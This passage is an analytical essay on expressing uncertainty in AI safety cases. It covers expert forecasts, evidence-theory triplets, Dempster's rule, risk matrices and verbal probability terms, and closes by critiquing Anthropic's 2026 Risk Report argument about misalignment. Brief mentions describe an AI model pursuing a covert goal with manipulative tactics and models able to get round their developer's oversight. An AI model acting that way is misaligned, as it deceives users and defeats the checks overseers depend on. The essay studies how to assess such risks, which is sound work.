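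Cooke's test questions would help identify good judges, but they need to resemble the real question. The company could ask its experts to predict unpublished results from other chatbot trials. But someone who is good at predicting effects after a month might still be bad at predicting them after a year, particularly for lonely people, whom the trials rarely include.

A 2022 tournament on existential risks scored people on how well they predicted each other's forecasts, as a substitute for checking long-range forecasts against outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, the best fifth at this task put the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 0.4 per cent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per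 cent. The paper suggests that the high scorers plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. Another possible explanation is that most forecasters gave low figures, so anyone who held a low figure and assumed that others agreed would score well.

### Disagreement that outlasts discussion

Delphi and IDEA rely on participants learning from each other when they exchange reasons. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, so the gap narrowed only from 250-fold to about 170-fold.

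The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly the harm would come. Nobody can check a thousand-year forecast in time to use it, but the result is mildly encouraging for work on gradual harms.

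*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing interviews with leading supporters and critics of AI on a popular podcast. On existential risk, jobs and human relationships, the two sides differed mostly about what causes what and what will happen next, rather than about moral values. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, but it may arrive only after the harm has occurred.

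Averaging makes little sense when a panel is split like this. The mean of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 per cent, but neither group believes either figure. A safety case that relies on such a panel should give both groups' estimates and show whether its conclusion holds under each.

### Why write the guess down?

The usual defence of these numbers is that a decision to release a product already contains a guess about its risks, and others can challenge that guess only if someone has recorded it. SaferAI publishes its figures so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. If the invented company's five experts agreed about every step except whether the loss persists, the company would know to pay for a longer follow-up. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong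 than a forecast of a "significant" rise.

A risk study can be useful even if its probabilities are unreliable, as the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was for nuclear power. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew some of its support for them. But the study had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators. In March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

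Readers may remember the number and forget how weak its basis was, as happened with the modelled frequencies of nuclear accidents. The defence also depends on somebody checking the guess, which rarely happens with slow harms. The company can arrange a check by having its experts record their predictions before it runs the year-long trial. If the true rise was above one point, the expert who said 25 per cent would have given that result 250 times the probability that the expert who said 0.1 per cent did. If it was below one point, the more sceptical expert would have given that result only 1.3 times the probability that the other did, and the company would still not know whom to trust about the next version.

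## Stating the estimate without hiding what is not known

The invented company's five experts gave probabilities from 0.1 to 25 per cent that a year's use of the assistant would push the harm above the one-point threshold. In its safety case, the company could report the median of 2 per cent, the whole range or just the word "unlikely". Each would be honest, but a reviewer would learn something different from each.

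The table compares six forms. Two of its terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning with incomplete evidence. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it.

| Form | The company's version | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 2 per cent | One figure that others can check | How much evidence supports it |
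| Range | 0.1 to 25 per cent | How far apart the answers are | Where most of them lie |
| Set of probabilities | 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 25 per cent | Every view | Which view deserves most trust |
| Belief and Plausibility | 0.12 and 0.32, from two people with separate evidence | Evidence for the harm, apart from missing evidence | How sharply the sources disagreed |
| Risk-matrix cell | Low likelihood, high severity: "medium" | A rough priority | Large differences within the cell |
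| Verbal category | "Unlikely" | A general impression | The number the writer had in mind |

A single probability shows which way the evidence points (its balance) but not how much evidence there is (its weight). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) draws this distinction and adds that evidence can be evenly balanced because there is too little of it or because some of it contradicts the rest. A company that reports a 50 per cent probability of harm might have run no studies, or it might have run ten and found harm in five.

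### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A range shows that nobody knows the exact probability, but it is easy to misread. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments on how people interpret ranges and finds that readers often seem to treat every value in a range as equally likely. Someone who did this with 0.1 to 25 per cent would settle on about 12 per cent, although three of the five experts said 2 per cent or less. Readers also tend to take a narrow range as a sign of expertise, which gives companies a reason to understate their doubts.

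A set of probabilities keeps more information than a range. The Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold precise opinions and who together represent one person's beliefs. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, illustrates the difference. The urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing blue is anywhere from zero to two-thirds, and so is the chance of drawing yellow. Those two ranges alone would allow both chances to be zero. The set rules this out because every member of the committee agrees that the two chances add up to two-thirds.

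When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Suppose the company runs another trial and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the harm exceeds the threshold as if it doesn't. The lowest of the five probabilities rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, and the highest from 25 to about 77 per cent. The highest odds are still 333 times the lowest. Only much stronger evidence would bring the probabilities close together.

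The company would gain nothing by stating a range of 0 to 100 per cent out of caution. Updating on new evidence never changes a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the range would stay the same however many trials the company ran.

### A die with three hidden faces

A range also can't distinguish evidence that a product is harmful from a lack of evidence that it is safe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using Belief and Plausibility to separate them. "P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The proposal responds to the 250-fold gap between the estimates of sceptical and concerned forecasters, which Lohn suspects comes partly from imprecise questions.

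In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because every face except the two known blanks could have a star. If asked for the probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, since a third of the visible faces have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces.

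Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet of evidence for the harm, evidence against it, and ignorance:

(*C*, *N*, *I*), where *C* + *N* + *I* = 1

An analyst obtains a triplet by judging how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur (*C*) and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The remainder is ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

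An analyst can also allow for an expert's reliability. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80 per cent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The remaining 0.2 is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right, so it counts as ignorance. In general, an expert with reliability *r* has the triplet

(*rC*, *rN*, 1 − *r* + *rI*)

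Suppose an expert gives (0.20, 0.80, 0) and the analyst considers the expert 30 per cent reliable. The triplet becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.70). Belief falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but Plausibility rises from 0.20 to 0.76, so discounting an expert who is fairly sure that a product is safe makes the harm more plausible. These results depend on the 30 per cent figure, which someone still has to choose.

### What "25 per cent" might mean

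To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and compares the other two parts:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) then give a probability of 0.25. In the first case, the expert has all the relevant evidence and most of it points away from catastrophe, so Plausibility is only 0.25. In the second, the expert knows almost nothing, so Plausibility is 0.997. A regulator might want more safeguards in the first case and more research in the second. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25 per cent" may mean (0.25, 0, 0.75), with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, rather than a probability.

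The sceptical and concerned forecasters could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give different probabilities. The triplets (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) have the same Belief, but their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.001. Lohn doubts that the two groups did agree. The concerned group cited cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics expected large changes to come slowly, so their Beliefs probably differed too.

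These conversions depend heavily on the formula. For (0.25, 0, 0.75) it gives a probability of 1, even though most of the triplet is ignorance. An analyst could instead split the ignorance equally, so that *p* = *C* + *I*/2. The triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which is almost entirely ignorance, would then give about 0.50 instead of 0.25. A probability of 0.25 could still come from different triplets, such as (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.05, 0.55, 0.40), but not from any with ignorance above one half. It is safer to ask experts for the triplet directly, as Lohn recommends, than to work backwards from a probability.

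### Combining two people's evidence

The company asks two people Lohn's questions. A counsellor who sees heavy chatbot users answers (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). A researcher who has run trials of a rival assistant answers (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). To combine their answers, the company uses a rule that Arthur Dempster published in 1967 and Glenn Shafer later developed into a theory of evidence. The rule multiplies each number in one answer by each number in the other.

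| | Researcher: harm (0.05) | Researcher: no harm (0.60) | Researcher: ignorance (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counsellor: harm (0.20)** | Harm 0.010 | Conflict 0.120 | Harm 0.070 |
| **Counsellor: no harm (0.30)** | Conflict 0.015 | No harm 0.180 | No harm 0.105 |
| **Counsellor: ignorance (0.50)** | Harm 0.025 | No harm 0.300 | Ignorance 0.175 |

Where one person has evidence and the other is ignorant, the evidence counts. Where one has evidence for the harm and the other has evidence against it, the product counts as conflict. The conflict, *K*, is 0.120 + 0.015 = 0.135. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − *K*, or 0.865, so that the parts again add up to one:

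- harm: 0.105 / 0.865 ≈ 0.12
- no harm: 0.585 / 0.865 ≈ 0.68
- ignorance: 0.175 / 0.865 ≈ 0.20

Belief is therefore 0.12 and Plausibility is 0.32. Plausibility is now lower than it was for either the counsellor (0.70) or the researcher (0.40) because each added separate evidence against the harm.

The combined Belief of 12 per cent and Plausibility of 32 per cent cannot be read as bounds on the probability of harm. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes the two measures as lower and upper bounds on a probability, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail when sources conflict, as it does here. Read as bounds, the counsellor's triplet allows 20 to 70 per cent and the researcher's allows 5 to 40. The combined range excludes 35 per cent, which both triplets allow, and includes 15 per cent, which the counsellor's excludes.

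Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If both people had only read the same trial and had both answered (0.05, 0.60, 0.35), the rule would count the trial twice, cutting ignorance from 0.35 to 0.13 and Plausibility from 0.40 to 0.17. For people who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part and rescales the results to add up to one. Pooling two identical triplets this way leaves them unchanged. Pooling the counsellor's and the researcher's original answers gives a Belief of 0.11 and a Plausibility of 0.55. The Plausibility that the company reports therefore depends heavily on whether the two have separate evidence.

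The analyst's guess about missing information can matter even more. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 0.32 if the rest of each judgement is ignorance, but only 0.04 if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe.

### When the sources contradict each other

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case, retold by Sentz and Ferson, in which Dempster's rule gives a startling answer. One doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Another is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also assigns 1 per cent to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their beliefs in it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. Belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought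 it very unlikely.

The error would be harder to notice in a safety case with only two outcomes, harm and no harm. Suppose one expert assigns 0.99 to harm and 0.01 to ignorance, and another assigns 0.99 to no harm and 0.01 to ignorance. Dempster's rule combines these into about 0.4975 for harm, 0.4975 for no harm and 0.005 for ignorance. A reader would see an even chance of harm and almost no ignorance, although two confident experts had contradicted each other. A company that uses the rule should therefore also publish the degree of conflict, which is 0.98 here.

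Sentz and Ferson describe several ways to fix this. An analyst can discount the sources before combining them, as Shafer proposed. Even a little doubt changes the result greatly. If each of Zadeh's doctors is 99 per cent reliable, Dempster's rule gives the tumour only about 1.5 per cent, and meningitis and concussion about 49 per cent each. Ronald Yager's rule instead counts the conflict between sources as ignorance, which becomes 0.9999 for the two doctors. For the counsellor and the researcher, Belief falls slightly to 0.11 and Plausibility rises from 0.32 to 0.42. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assumes only that at least one source is right, and it gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of about 0.02.

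Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the strange answer on the way Zadeh set up the problem. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for the statistical language R, cites a 2005 paper by R. Haenni that argues this. In Zadeh's problem, the first doctor completely rules out concussion and the second completely rules out meningitis. If both are entirely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed. The answer comes from treating the doctors as infallible, and an analyst who recorded some doubt about each would not get it. The same doubt is warranted for experts on AI, since none has a track record that would justify treating them as infallible.

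None of these repairs shows that triplets are more accurate than probabilities. Lohn acknowledges that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) finds that evidence theory relies heavily on subjective inputs and lacks a common standard for calibration. Lohn argues mainly that triplets make people explain what they know, and this could help a safety case even if the numbers are rough.

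### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would say that ordinary probability can already express ignorance. A coin known to be fair and a coin whose bias is completely unknown both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on the first toss. After eight heads in ten tosses, the chance for the fair coin is still 50 per cent, but someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would give the other coin a 75 per cent chance. The probability moves further for the second coin because less was known about it at the start. A company could therefore publish a full distribution for the size of the harm, or state how much its estimate would change after another trial.

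The usual answer is that the starting distribution also needs a basis. Sentz and Ferson describe a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert gives component A a 30 per cent chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B or C. An analyst who splits the remaining 70 per cent equally gives B and C 35 per cent each, although the expert has no basis for either figure. If C is then found to be two separate parts, the same method lowers B's share to about 23 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything about B. Evidence theory instead assigns the 70 per cent to "B or C" without dividing it.

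Bayesians also appeal to a betting argument, the Dutch book. Suppose someone treats the company's combined Beliefs as fair prices. She sells two bets: one, priced at 12p, pays £1 if the harm exceeds the threshold, and the other, priced at 68p, pays £1 if it does not. She collects 80p but must pay out £1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 20p. She could not face a guaranteed loss if her prices obeyed the rules of probability.

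But she does not have to buy and sell at the same price. She could buy the bet on harm for up to 12p, sell it for 32p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody could then guarantee that she loses. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Bradley criticises the Dutch book and other standard arguments for precise probabilities, and defends using sets of probabilities instead.

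People offered bets on Ellsberg's urn often treat ignorance differently from chance. Many would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. According to the Encyclopedia, some experiments find this pattern less often than people had assumed. It may also reflect a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. Even if the pattern is common, it isn't necessarily rational, and the deeper disagreement is about what an ideal reasoner would do. Bayesians think only limited computing power and self-knowledge keep people from having precise probabilities, while their opponents think poor evidence would prevent even an ideal reasoner from having them.

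Sets of probabilities also have a problem called dilation, in which new information makes a range wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. An insider who knows whether the assistant is harmful then says that "the coin landed heads" and "the assistant is harmful" are either both true or both false. The chance of heads was exactly 50 per cent, but it now equals the chance that the assistant is harmful, which is between 0.1 and 25 per cent. If the insider had said that exactly one of the statements was true, the chance of heads would be between 75 and 99.9 per cent. Critics find it absurd that either statement from the insider turns a precise probability into a vague one, but a defender can reply that the insider has linked the coin toss to a question that nobody understands well.

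The Bayesian's stronger argument is that anyone who reports a range also needs a rule for acting on it, because the woman in the betting example can refuse to bet, but the company must either release the assistant or hold it back. The two sides ask for similar things in the report itself. A company that takes the Bayesian approach should publish its starting distribution and show how the result changes under different ones, which is close to publishing a set of probabilities.

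### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Risk matrices avoid these debates by using broad bands. One axis gives the likelihood of a harm, the other its severity, and each cell has a risk level such as low, medium or high. The European Code accepts these matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that organisations used them in areas from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

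Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a matrix of four cells. A hazard that is high on both scales is a high risk, one that is low on both is a low risk, and the other two cells are medium. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and suppose that more severe hazards are rarer, so that

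frequency = 0.75 − severity

The matrix rates a hazard with a severity of 0.10 and a frequency of 0.65 as medium, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. It rates a hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a frequency of 0.40 as low, but that hazard's risk is 0.14, more than twice as high. Every medium hazard on the line has a risk below 0.125 and every low one has a risk above it, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random.

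The reversal occurs when frequency falls as severity rises. Harms from AI advice may well follow this pattern, with mild reliance common and complete dependence rare. To test how much the reversal matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards. The matrix rated two of these as medium, though their risks were 0.21 and 0.50, and rated a real virus with a risk of 3 as low. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't determine them.

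The real data did show a different weakness. The matrix put risks ranging from 0.003 to 3 in the same low category, hiding a thousandfold difference. If the invented company borrowed this study's frequency bands, its five experts' answers would fall into three of them, so it would have to pick one and conceal the disagreement. Matrices also can't add risks together, which is a serious gap when a harm builds up gradually. Vatanpour and colleagues report that, according to the international standard on risk assessment, no particular number of low risks equals a medium one.

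### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Describing a probability in words avoids false precision, but official bodies define the same words differently. In Teigen's comparison of three scales, "unlikely" means 10 to 33 per cent for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 0 to 33 per cent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 10 to 40 per cent for NATO. A 35 per cent chance of harm is therefore "unlikely" on NATO's scale and "about as likely as not" on the other two.

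Most readers don't look up the definitions of probability words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 per cent on average. A link to a table of definitions raised this only to 39 per cent, and fewer than half of the readers given the link clicked on it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66 per cent. Readers had more trouble with "unlikely" than with "very unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". On average, they put it at 29 per cent in these sentences and 22 per cent on its own, while readers of climate reports in an earlier study had put it at 44 per cent.

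Experts as well as patients can misinterpret words such as "likely" and "rare". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took a "likely" avalanche to mean a chance of 50 per cent or less, and one put it at 8 per cent. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18 per cent on average, compared with 2.1 per cent among those who saw the equivalent number.

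Wording can also affect a decision without changing the probability. In an experiment Teigen describes, people advised a woman on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, although people take both phrases to mean about 30 to 35 per cent. Of those who saw only a number, 58 per cent recommended it. Similarly, a reviewer might be alarmed to read that there is "some possibility of lost autonomy" but reassured to read that "it is quite uncertain that users lose autonomy".

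Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to translate 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. A company that let simulated experts answer in words would have to allow for this difference.

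The invented company can keep the word "unlikely" if it defines the harm and prints the figures beside the word. Its safety case could define the harm as more than one extra user in a hundred losing the ability to decide alone after a year, and call it "unlikely (five experts: 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 25 per cent)". It could then add the counsellor's and the researcher's triplets, their conflict of 0.135 and the rule used to combine them. A reviewer who thinks the counsellor and the researcher relied on the same evidence could redo the calculation with logarithmic pooling and get a Plausibility of 0.55 instead of 0.32.

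## Arguing for safety without a number

The invented company can report its experts' estimates, but they range from 0.1 to 25 per cent, and a reviewer cannot tell from the figures which end to believe. A qualitative argument gives reasons through the safety case's tree of claims and sub-claims. No step needs a probability, although a careful writer says how confident they are in each.

### Splitting the claim

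The top-level claim of a safety case should describe an outcome. Buhl and colleagues contrast outcome claims with claims about a product's design or how its developer tested it. A developer could truthfully say that it tested an assistant with the best available methods even if the assistant harms a million people.

At each split, the writer states an inference rule that explains why the sub-claims together imply the claim above them. The right rule depends on how the harm comes about. If the harm requires every step in a chain, the writer only has to show that one step doesn't happen. If it can come about by several routes, the writer has to address each route and argue that the list is complete. The company's scenario about the woman in a new city is a chain, so a safeguard that kept her asking her friends might break it. That safeguard wouldn't help the husband whose wife brings the assistant's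 answer to every discussion, because that harm comes about by a different route.

An argument can reach a false conclusion even when every sub-claim is true, if the rule for combining them is wrong. Suppose the company shows that the assistant's advice on each of three topics, work, money and family, leaves an extra 0.4 per cent of users unable to decide alone. Each figure is below the one-point threshold. But if these are different people, the total is 1.2 points, which is above the threshold, and the rule "small in every part, therefore small overall" has led to a false conclusion.

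The lowest claims rest on evidence, and the writer lists the assumptions behind that evidence. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the capability tests include a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and build software around it. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. The company's trial needs a similar condition because its volunteers used an assistant with a particular memory and manner. An update that let the assistant recall a year of conversations would make the trial's results much less relevant.

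### Four kinds of argument

For catastrophic risks, Buhl and colleagues describe three kinds of argument: the system cannot cause the harm, it will not use its abilities to do so, or safeguards keep the risk low. Developers can also argue that their system adds little to the harm that existing technology causes. All four arguments are harder to support when the harm is manipulation or loss of autonomy.

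An argument that the model *cannot* cause a harm needs tests in which skilled people try hard to make it succeed, and a reason to think that a model that fails those tests poses little danger elsewhere. This argument is hard to make about manipulation for any leading model, given the changes of opinion that the UK AI Security Institute and Akbulut and colleagues measured. It hardly applies to loss of autonomy, because it assumes that the harm requires some advanced ability, and people might stop deciding for themselves because a fairly ordinary assistant is convenient.

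A developer who argues that the model *does not tend to* cause harm needs evidence from realistic use. Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative tactics that a model with a covert goal used. The invented company would want the same count for an assistant with no covert goal, in conversations as long as those its users have. For autonomy, it would also have to decide what counts as a harmful tendency, because recommending a choice when the user asked for one is ordinary helpfulness but also the first step in the company's scenario.

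A safety case that relies on a safeguard needs evidence that the safeguard reduces harm. Suppose the assistant asks users what they are inclined to do before it recommends anything. The company could record that the assistant asks this question in 98 per cent of relevant conversations, but that would only show that the feature works as designed. People in a hurry may type "don't know" and wait for the recommendation. To find out whether the question protects anyone, the company would have to give it to a random half of a trial group and compare the two halves on the decision test.

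The argument that the *added harm is small* depends on what people would otherwise do. Someone without the assistant might ask a rival chatbot, an internet forum or a relative, so the comparison group should keep its usual alternatives. But the baseline changes over time. If each new version adds half a point of harm compared with the last, every version stays within a one-point limit, yet after three versions the total is 1.5 points. Several companies could also make this argument at once, each citing the others' products as the alternative. A safety case that relies on added harm should therefore report the total harm as well.

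### An argument for the assistant

The company's first draft had two sub-claims, one about single conversations and one about repeated use. It has since defined the harm as failing a decision test after a year. The trial counts anyone who fails, whether one conversation or five hundred caused it, so the claim about single conversations no longer supports the conclusion and belongs in a separate argument about manipulation. The revised argument follows.

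The top-level claim is that over a year of ordinary consumer use, the current version of the assistant raises the share of users who can no longer make decisions on their own by at most one percentage point.

- **After twelve weeks, the rise among volunteers is at most one point.** The evidence is the trial, which found a rise of 0.6 points.
- **The rise stays at or below one point for the rest of the year.** The evidence is the judgement of the three experts who put the chance of a larger rise at 2 per cent or less.
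- **The volunteers resemble the 20 million users.** The evidence is a comparison of their ages, households and habits.

The inference rule is that if the volunteers would stay within the limit for a year, and users respond as the volunteers do, then users stay within it too.

**Assumptions:** the assistant does not change, the decision test measures the right ability, and few people in the comparison group used a rival chatbot.

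None of the sub-claims is secure. The trial supports the first but does not establish it, because its interval reached 1.3 points, which is above the threshold. The third is doubtful if few of the volunteers live alone. The second is the weakest, because nobody has measured anything after the twelfth week. The effect was 0.6 points by then, so it can grow by only two-thirds before it crosses the threshold. If it grew in proportion to time, it would reach 2.6 points in a year. It might instead level off, since reliance approaches a ceiling in Oberman's model, but a person's skills could keep fading after their reliance stops growing.

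The company could fix the argument by claiming only that the assistant is safe for twelve weeks. That claim would be honest, but people will use the assistant for longer. The current argument does not support release, and no one could have seen this from the median estimate of 2 per cent.

### The structure of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the method at full scale. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most explicit structure. Roughly, Anthropic calls a model misaligned when a reasonable, fully informed person would find its internal processing unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly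 objectionable, and that processing could affect what the model does.

The argument starts from the total catastrophic harm that one should expect from misalignment after all precautions. Anthropic divides this into harm through eight named pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It then divides the first part by the kind of misalignment. Some kinds are already known. Others are unknown, and these are either pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow conditions. For each kind,

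expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic rates most of these factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with the harm | Rated with the chance | Low |

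In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim. The split into kinds of misalignment and the formula are true by definition, since every misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not. Mowshowitz doubts that they are useful, because nobody knows how to measure the terms, but they do make it easy to see where someone disagrees. He largely accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but finds the argument about context-dependent misalignment weak because it rests mostly on Anthropic's experience. He rejects the claim that Anthropic would probably prevent the harm from pervasive misalignment it had failed to notice.

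Anthropic concludes that these ratings imply a very low risk through the eight pathways, but rates the risk "low" because it has become less certain. It had called the corresponding risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

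Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and notes that Anthropic's own claims required it. Anthropic also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total risk is a sum of harms and cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so Anthropic could not rate it "very low."

Raising a rating because of doubt seems sensible, but the formula doesn't set how much doubt it takes to move the rating from one word to the next. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the incidents made Anthropic twice as worried or twenty times as worried.

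### What happens when words are multiplied

Official bodies disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean, and combining such words makes the problem worse. If "low" means between 1 and 10 per cent, the product of two low factors is anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent, a hundredfold range. The sum of three low risks is between 3 and 30 per cent, and few people would call 30 per cent low.

Anthropic gives no rating in the table for the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause, and this omission matters more than the vague wording of the other ratings. "Very low" could reasonably be read as a 0.5 per cent chance, and "somewhat low" as a 20 per cent share not prevented. Multiplying the two gives one in a thousand. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected harm would be a thousand deaths, which is hard to classify without a scale for harm.

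A safety case can also confuse the chance of preventing harm with the share of harm prevented. The formula uses the share of harm that remains after precautions, but several of Anthropic's claims describe harm as "likely to be mitigated", which sounds like a statement about chance. The two can differ widely. If a developer prevents eight incidents that would have cost €1 million each and misses two that cost €20 million each, it has prevented 80 per cent of the incidents but only 17 per cent of the harm.

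The factors may also depend on each other, as the steps of a scenario can. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If, hypothetically, the first claim had a 10 per cent chance of being false, there would be at least a 10 per cent chance of those other claims all failing together.

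| | First claim true (90%) | First claim false (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of unknown misalignment | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Product | 0.1% | 18% | 1.9% |

An assessor who rated each factor separately and multiplied the averages would get 2.9 per cent × 18 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent. The correct answer is 1.9 per cent, almost four times as much, because precautions work badly in the same world where misalignment is more likely. Mowshowitz's objection about pervasive misalignment follows the same reasoning. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped notice, so one should not assume that precautions would work as well as usual.

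A developer can reduce these problems without switching to exact probabilities. It could define each word as a range, state its unit of harm, and rate each factor assuming the earlier ones have happened. The ranges would still be wide, but a reviewer could check whether the final word follows from the others.

### When the evidence is that nothing turned up

Much of Anthropic's argument takes the form "we have not seen this, and we probably would have". The first claim matters so much because it supports the "we probably would have" part. The form is reasonable. Someone who searches a small, well-lit room for an elephant and finds none has excellent evidence that there isn't one.

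How far silence should reassure anyone depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the probability of a problem before the search and *s* the chance that the search would find it if it existed. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose a problem has a 10 per cent probability of existing and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 95 per cent chance of catching the problem, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent. If it had a 50 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 5.3 per cent. If *s*, the chance of catching the problem, is zero, the probability stays at 10 per cent however long the search lasts, which is more or less what happened with the invented company's count of zero reports.

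Searching again helps if the second search can find what the first would miss. Two independent searches, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, bring the 10 per cent down to 2.7 per cent if neither finds anything. If both share a blind spot, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 5.3 per cent, so a long list of reassuring tests may provide no more evidence than a single test.

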